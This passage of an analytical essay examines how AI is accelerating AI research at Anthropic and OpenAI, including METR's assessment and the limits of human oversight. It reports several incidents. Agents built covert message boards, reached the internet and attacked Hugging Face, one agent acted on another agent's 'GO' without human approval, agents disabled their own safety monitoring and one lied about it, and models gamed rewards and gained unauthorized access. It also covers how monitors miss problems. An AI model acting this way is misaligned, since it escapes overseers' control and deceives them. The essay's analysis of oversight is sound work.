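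How much time a 46% success rate saves depends on what happens to the failures. Suppose researchers hand 100 three-hour tasks to an AI, spend 20 minutes (a guess) checking each result, and redo the 54 failures from scratch. They spend about 195 hours instead of 300, so they work about 1.5 times as fast. The gain is larger if they can use something from the failed attempts.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so a system can qualify even if it finishes fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks alone. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes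 this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Such a system would therefore take over part of *decide*, where agents now contribute least.

### How Anthropic measures the work that Claude leads

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 comes from an index that Claude helped to build. The company introduced it in September, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and IT之家 describes how it works:

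1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, of which 378 are the most specific.
3. Claude researched how people and AI carry out each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude model rated how much of it AI does, from AL0 (nothing useful) to AL5 (everything).

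More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. If 26% was at AL4, nearly two-thirds was at AL3. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

The underlying change may have been less sudden than that jump suggests. A task counts only once its rating rises from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were close to that threshold in February, a moderately better model could have moved many of them past it at once. The tasks now at AL3 could produce another large jump in the same way, or very little change if they are harder to hand over.

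Claude is also rating work done by Claude. It might rate that work too generously, or it might believe internal documents in which engineers exaggerate how much they delegate. Having people rate a random sample of the tasks would help to check this, but it wouldn't fix the choice of source material. Two people may decide to drop a project in a five-minute corridor conversation and leave no written record, so an index based on records could easily miss some of the most important human work.

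### Counting code and agent hours

The amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged per person per day was steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

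Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of labor.

The wording of the company's staff poll avoids that problem. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the overall picture plausible.

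Some programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and there are other good reasons to discount such answers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and thought it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. The March poll had a decent sample, but it still asked people to imagine doing their present job without tools that many of them had used daily for months.

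OpenAI measures agents' working time instead. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Kahn took this to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures total running time across all agents running in parallel, or 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human day. It includes the subagents that other agents start. An agent that takes three hours on a job counts three times as much as one that finishes it in one, and a night spent on a dead end counts too.

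The total is also spread very unevenly among researchers. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. By the November report, the median had risen to $2,400, and Udinmwen mentions researchers who used up to $23,000 a day. Newer models can cost more per word, so spending may have grown faster than use. Even so, a typical researcher at OpenAI now has far more help from AI than in the summer.

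Experiments are a more direct measure of progress than code or agent hours, since a laboratory has to test an idea before it can improve a model. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its supply of chips also grew a lot over this time. Researchers might therefore have run more experiments even without agents. The count also doesn't show whether the experiments were any good.

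### Where the work piles up

If engineers write eight times as much code, they also have eight times as much to review. A hypothetical engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would now need the whole working day. *When AI builds itself* warns that human review will hold up AI development if people can't keep pace with what Claude writes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, review is already holding up development at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

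Anthropic has responded by having Claude review code too. The company checked past failures on its claude.ai website and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them and missed the rest. That's still useful, because the engineers who wrote the code are very good and had missed those bugs. But finding mistakes in people's code is a different test from finding them in Claude's, since a model that overlooks a problem when writing code may overlook it again when reviewing it.

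Code is easier to review when it is good. Anthropic's staff don't entirely agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than people's in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The company expects that once the quality is equal, people will stop writing code and only review it. Review would then be nearly all of engineers' work, so a faster Claude would increase their output only a little unless they also read less of the code or trusted the automated reviewer more.

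Work also piles up before the coding, in choosing which experiments to run. When an agent can run almost any experiment a researcher thinks of, there aren't enough chips for all of them, so someone has to choose. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks compute may matter more as other obstacles disappear. A bad choice now wastes mostly chip time, where it once also wasted a researcher's week, but an agent can use up chip time much faster than a person could.

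### Can Claude choose the next step?

Anthropic tested a small part of this judgment. It looked through real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found a moment in each session when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It then showed several Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

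At 129 moments where the researcher had chosen badly, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. The researcher's bad choices left a lot of room to do better. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the best model did better only about 20% of the time.

These two results together give a rough idea of when Claude should be in charge. Suppose Claude makes every decision, and count a tie as a win for the researcher. Claude's choices are then better more than half the time only if researchers go wrong at more than 68% of such moments:

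0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.5

Researchers at a leading laboratory surely do better than that. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell when to take its advice. That may be hard, because someone who has just chosen the wrong approach usually thinks it is the right one.

A flaw in the judging affects both figures. The judge knew how the researcher's choice turned out, but nobody tried Claude's proposal. This favored Claude at the bad moments, where the researcher's choice had visibly failed, and favored the researcher at the good ones. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either percentage alone, because all the models faced the same moments.

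Anthropic regards the result as an early signal that AI is getting better at research judgment. It also argues that the judgment AI still lacks may matter less than people think, because ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude does this kind of work well, so even if it never acquires good research taste, each person can steer far more work than before.

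This convincingly explains why a partial loop can be fast, but it's a less convincing reason to expect a full one. The test included small decisions, such as choosing a good next step in a debugging session, but none as large as choosing which design to scale up for the next frontier run.

### Whether the models improved faster

None of these figures measures how quickly the models improved. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best attempt to do so. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people's time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly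 for analyzing the data.

The assessors saw more than outsiders usually do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models. They mostly had to rely on numbers that Anthropic had produced.

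The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

"Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. From METR's graph, dprkay (2026) estimates in *dprkay's Shortform* that the recent trend is 29 points a year, which puts the earlier one at about 15. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. If Anthropic's points are worth the same, the earlier trend is equivalent to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year, and the recent one to a nearly ninetyfold increase. Such a large increase is a reason for caution, because part of the gain may come from training on the kinds of tasks found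 in benchmarks, which would raise the scores more than the models' general ability.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, they would make later gains look too large and inflate the 1.9 figure.

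It also matters whether the scores jumped once or began to climb faster. Mythos belongs to a larger class of models than Opus, and a company can't count on a gain from switching to a larger class every year. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models' scores rule this out. dprkay found that the data also fit well with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep from then on. That acceleration is smaller than METR's but still substantial.

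| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, with fewer internal models | about 1.7 times |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |

All of these figures are above one, so progress on measurable tasks has very probably sped up. METR estimates a speedup of "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not establish whether the models are also improving twice as fast at work that no computer can check.

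### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace picked up in late 2025.

If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be multiplying Anthropic's progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. In the simple model where each human advance leads to *k* more through AI, that gives a *k* of about 0.4, well short of the 1 needed for a self-sustaining loop. This estimate of *k* could be too low, because advances from recent months haven't yet had time to produce all their further advances.

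Progress depends on chips and experiments as well as people, so researchers must have sped up more than model progress did. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The calculation assumes that models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress, and compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times as fast.

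Better algorithms come from labor and experimental compute. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, progress rises with the square root of labor. Researchers then have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because a laboratory that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. A tenfold speed-up of this kind, in which each researcher does ten days' work in a day, is worth more than a team ten times the size.

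Anthropic's employees informally report about a twelvefold gain from the latest internal models. That's close to Cotra's figure of ten, but the agreement doesn't prove much, because estimates range from five to forty and almost any answer from the staff would agree with one of them. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labor would double overall progress, and thinks that a model from the AI Futures Project implies about eightfold. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or roughly fortyfold.

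The result is relevant to whether experimental compute is already a hard limit. In the stricter of Whitfill and Wu's two models, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments. If AI labor caused most of the speed-up, either Anthropic had not yet reached that limit or its growing stock of chips had raised it. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

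### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Readers can check very little of this argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted text and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

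According to Cotra, Anthropic's redactions left in the benchmark trend but removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. The public can therefore debate the 1.9 figure but has to take the 80% figure largely on trust. There is some reason to trust METR, because Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a large acceleration, and METR itself warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment, though not all, judged a doubling likely.

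Brinsa also describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

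A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold there. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that the company has already met it.

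An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A company that waits for clear proof of a doubling will probably find out months after it happened, so a doubling threshold works better if the company acts when a doubling becomes plausible.

### A second company's measurements

METR examined one company, and its estimate shrank when it added other developers' models, so data from a second company are valuable. OpenAI's November report divides the company's measurements into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code, experiments and OpenAI ECI, the company's own series for the capabilities index. Only OpenAI ECI measures how good the models are. OpenAI had warned in September that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't increase as much as its counts of code and experiments, and a capability series is the right way to check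 for that gap.

An index like this can't show the cause of a speed-up. A steeper curve could come from more chips, better data or larger models, as well as from AI systems doing research. To separate these causes, outsiders would need OpenAI's training compute and the dates when its staff began to use each model, along with the scores. They would also need scores for unreleased models, since researchers inside the company may use a model for months before the public does.

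*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the public evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It expects them to track the measurements it now reports itself, including how much of its research Claude leads.

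## Incident reports and the value of human oversight

A person who checks an agent's work can make the loop safer. She can catch a flaw before the company builds it into the next model, and she can stop the process if something looks wrong. Checking the work regularly also keeps her good enough at the research to judge it.

All of this can fail even while she still has the job. Agents may produce far more than she can read. If they are usually right, she may stop checking closely, and a company with fast rivals has little reason to make her slow down. She is then in the loop in name only, because the company still asks for her approval but would have built the same model without it.

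In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published enough about their monitoring, failures and pauses to test both arguments, although they mostly chose what to publish.

### How a flaw reaches the next model

A model can pass on its flaws because it helps make its successor's training tasks, data and code. For example, a model might write the scoring code for a set of programming tasks and accidentally give full marks to programs that only look finished. The next model trains on those tasks, learns to write such programs, and then writes scoring code for the model after it.

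Chan and colleagues also worry that a model with bad aims could "poison" its successor. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which models secretly changed code, or mislabeled transcripts (records of what an AI wrote and did) to influence what happened later. These staged scenarios are evidence that models can behave this way, but not that any model has sabotaged a real successor.

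*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two problems that Anthropic caught while training Mythos Preview in February 2026. Staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, went back to a version without these habits, and changed the tasks that had caused them. Anthropic had been slower to catch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to cheat, which it discovered only late in training.

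By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each one, and problems built up faster than people could fix them. In April, the company froze all changes to its main set of tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating or being impossible, and returned them to the set only after repairing them.

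Human reviewers sometimes made things worse. In some cases, the automated monitors correctly flagged a flawed task, but reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm, so the task stayed in training longer than it should have. A company that counted only human sign-offs would have recorded these cases as successful oversight.

To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Because the experiment used only flawed tasks, it can't show how much harm a few overlooked ones do in an ordinary training run, but it does suggest that spending a month checking tasks is worthwhile.

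### What fifty transcripts a week can catch

People see very little of what a model does once it is at work inside the company. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its automatic controls blocked about one agent action in 47,000. Its monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those went to people. If each transcript takes 20 minutes to read, 50 take about 17 hours, and reading all 100,000 would keep more than 800 people busy full-time.

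The blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the controls miss a lot. If one action in 47,000 is harmful, the controls may be catching everything. If one in 10,000 is harmful, they are missing at least 79% of the harmful actions. Anthropic would need to know the true rate of harmful actions to tell which is the case.

The monitors have to discard nearly everything they flag. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August report, notes that the second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms.

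The filter can make reviewers much more useful even if it misses more than half of the real problems. Suppose the 100,000 flagged transcripts include 100 real problems, and the filter keeps 40 of them along with 540 false alarms. Reviewers who read 50 of these a week at random will find three or four real problems a week on average. Without the filter, they would find one every 20 weeks.

With these invented numbers, people would quickly notice a bad habit that showed up in 100 transcripts a week, while a problem that appeared in only one transcript would have about a 3% chance of reaching a person. This kind of human review is therefore much better at finding habits than single acts, but a single bad change to the training code could damage a successor.

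Oversight is less likely to catch a problem if an AI can tell when it isn't being monitored. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. A METR staff member who tested the monitoring system found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz suggests giving every output some random chance of review, which would at least prevent a model from knowing that a particular output would go unreviewed.

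The evidence on code review has similar limits. The estimate that Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of past claude.ai bugs covers only bugs that engineers had missed, so it doesn't measure how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss. If people miss 10% of serious bugs, an automated reviewer that finds a third of those would bring the figure below 7%, which is a good reason to use both kinds of review. Mowshowitz infers from the risk report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code review, but the estimate doesn't justify relying that much on automated review.

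Operators can miss even an AI's refusal to do a task, which is much easier to spot than subtle sabotage. During some of Anthropic's alignment research, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and their operators found out only from a manual review three days later, according to a news story on Webull.

People also seem to check less as they get used to an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on Claude Code users. Experienced users are more likely to let the agent work without approving each step, but they interrupt it at about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

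That is a sensible way to supervise an agent if the user can tell when something is going wrong. But in work sent through Anthropic's API, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the AI's actions on simple tasks and only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to see. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* also describes people who set the direction for Claude but vary in how much of its output they understand.

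There is less evidence on whether researchers are losing the ability to judge AI's work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found both hope and concern about how AI was changing their jobs. A survey can't show whether they have become worse at spotting mistakes. A company could find out by giving staff work with known errors in it every few months and recording how many of the errors they find.

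### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents found ways to leave each other messages and get online, and some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

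People had several chances to prevent this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, during training, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the faults they knew about, which also happened to erase the board, and let testing resume.

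By July 8 the agents had a new board, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI's security alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests at any point, but the people with the authority to do so didn't know what was happening. The scale of the incident made it hard to find out even afterward. Early accounts involved one or two agents, but a METR investigation found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Reading them all at one a minute would take a person about seven months of full-time work.

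OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works), but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably right, though OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for. To prevent the breach, someone would also have had to take the alert more seriously than the warning signs in May.

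The company therefore now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would also help with the kind of mistake Anthropic's reviewers made, because staff who are unsure must now pause the activity. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown without any human decision. Taking people out of that step could make the loop safer as long as they still decide when to restart, because agents can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes.

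The agents also had a kind of approval process of their own. One agent stopped because it had been about to harm a real system outside its task. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and went ahead, though no person had approved it. Some agents refused to take part, but this didn't stop the others.

Better human judgment could have helped before the test began. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.

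In October, OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In each, an agent took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, a person who gives an instruction hasn't approved everything an agent reads into it, and can't rely on the agent's account of what it did.

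Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that advanced models can manipulate their chain of thought and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing one. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Oversight will have little effect on the pace unless companies slow down when they can't monitor their models.

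### What pauses say about who is in charge

A company that can stop its own training has authority over the loop, however much of the work AI does. OpenAI has used that authority at least twice. After it discovered the July break-in, it temporarily shut down the service its models train in. It also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, which it announced in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second halt after a research model gained limited internet access. From September 20 to October 1, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models. OpenAI can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

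People did exercise control in both halts, but after something had gone wrong. Halting one model also doesn't necessarily stop the research. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

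Judging by these figures, Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction limited work on the model that worried OpenAI, as the company intended. But it did not reduce the computing available to the loop, and progress on other models can still help to build a successor. To slow the whole loop, a government would have to limit what companies could do with the freed chips.

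Anthropic has also stopped work that its staff wanted to continue. Besides freezing its training tasks in April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after security incidents of its own.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, so the delay is better evidence that people can slow the self-improvement loop before a failure forces them to.

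The delay may have little effect on how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days. This is probably because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the training run will start later but with better algorithms. Other companies also keep working.

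Two or three days is very little time for the rest of the world to prepare. But the delay was meant to make the next model safer, and the estimate doesn't measure how much safer it will be. Six weeks of security work could prevent a serious incident even if it hardly changed when dangerous capabilities arrived.

Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This gives people a chance to find a flaw before the model helps build its successor. As with the one-month review in the earlier example, the wait would matter more as generations got shorter. Whether two weeks is long enough depends on how quickly people notice problems. It would have been enough to discover the refusals that Anthropic's operators missed for three days, but not the incident that Anthropic took three months to find.

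None of these pauses lasted long enough to test what a company would do if it were losing badly to its rivals. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who was ahead. A company that believes this has a reason to keep its own pauses short.

### How much goes unseen

Anthropic took three months to find an incident that happened in April 2026. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office points out that Anthropic began to search its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Casar's office doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them.

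The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, according to Goryachev. Anthropic later searched about 481 million and found one additional serious case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic flagged 9.2 million for closer review and used its own models to help work out what had happened. The second search was 3,400 times larger and found only one more case, which is mildly reassuring. But if Claude doesn't recognize some kind of misbehavior, both searches would have missed it.

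A search also can't find what nobody recorded. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models. The same setting turned off both the filters and the logging of suspicious messages, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could still go back to the raw conversations, but for almost a year its review system had received no warnings from about 133 million exchanges.

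Companies don't always disclose the incidents they know about. Kahn mentions evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company hadn't disclosed it. When OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face incident, it asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warning signs in May and the agents' return to OpenAI's network after July 13.

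The number of published incidents is a poor measure of how often AI misbehaves, because it can rise when agents get worse or when companies search harder. It is an equally poor measure of what human oversight achieves, because fixing a bad training task rarely leads to an incident report.

Companies could estimate how many problems they miss by having two teams search the same records independently. If each team finds 20 problems and 10 are the same, each has found half of what the other found. The records then probably contain about 40 problems, of which the teams have found 30. This only works if the teams don't tend to miss the same problems, so two copies of Claude would be a bad choice. A company can also plant known problems and count how many its monitors and reviewers catch, which is the most direct way to find out whether its people are still overseeing the loop.

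## What experts and scenario writers expect

Companies can measure how well people oversee today's loop, but forecasters can only estimate whether it will still need people in a few years. Their forecasts are better evidence of what informed people believe than of what will happen, because nobody has seen a full loop and many forecasters rely on the same few studies. The best-informed people also tend to have the most at stake. Researchers at AI companies, for example, can see unreleased models, but their employers raise money on the promise of rapid progress.

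### The path AI researchers described

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They invited 182, many of whom they found through personal contacts or through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were in academia and five worked elsewhere.

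Seventeen of them described much the same path, in which AI first makes researchers faster, then handles parts of a project while people keep the overall direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor expected that people would be the bottleneck by then and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear route to recursive self-improvement through gradual progress, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another proved wrong, and that academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding or, as one PhD student put it, being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some company researchers acknowledged that firm believers tend to leave academia for the companies, and skeptics pointed out that companies with investors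 to impress have a reason to exaggerate. These explanations are all plausible, so a researcher's employer can help explain their forecast without showing whether it is right.

Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth. These views are compatible, since an unlikely event can still be the one most worth worrying about. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. (One person coded the interviews, with Claude sorting participants' positions for the charts, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have agreed.)

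The interviews are most useful for the milestones that participants named, because some can now be checked. Eight people mentioned coding ability. Others wanted to see AI complete 40-hour tasks, make researchers ten times as productive, or train a small language model with very little help. A year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and some of the company's staff informally estimated their productivity gain at about twelvefold. In April 2026, METR estimated that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure. AI has now reached or nearly reached several of the milestones, and progress has sped up, but not enough to fit years of progress into months.

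A PhD student set a harder test, in which AI would have to propose a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on models with around 30 billion parameters. The student expected AI to pass within a year or two. The agents in PostTrainBench were far from this in March 2026, since nearly all of them used the simplest existing method.

### How *AI 2027* compares with 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar path with dates and numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. A dramatic scenario attracts more readers than a cautious one, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues also put their reputations at risk by making predictions precise enough for anyone to grade.

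The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. At each stage, it gives a multiplier for how many times faster the company's algorithms improve than they would if people worked without AI.

| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write code well under careful management | 1.5 |
| Late 2026 | The same, with an improved model | about 2 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best research engineers, but choose experiments like a below-average company scientist | 3 |
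| March 2027 | Do all coding better than the best engineer | 5 |
| August 2027 | Do all AI research better than the best researcher | 25 |
| November 2027 | Far surpass the best AI researcher | 250 |
| December 2027 | Far surpass the best people at every intellectual task | 2,000 |

The multipliers from March 2027 onward come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It assumes that the AI of March 2027 makes coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

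The later figures depend heavily on intuition. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people alone would need 19 years to turn the AI of August 2027 into the AI of November 2027, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. In the scenario, AI does this work in a few months because it is so much faster than people. Their 80% interval for the final stage ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so citing only "December 2027" makes their forecast seem much more precise than it was.

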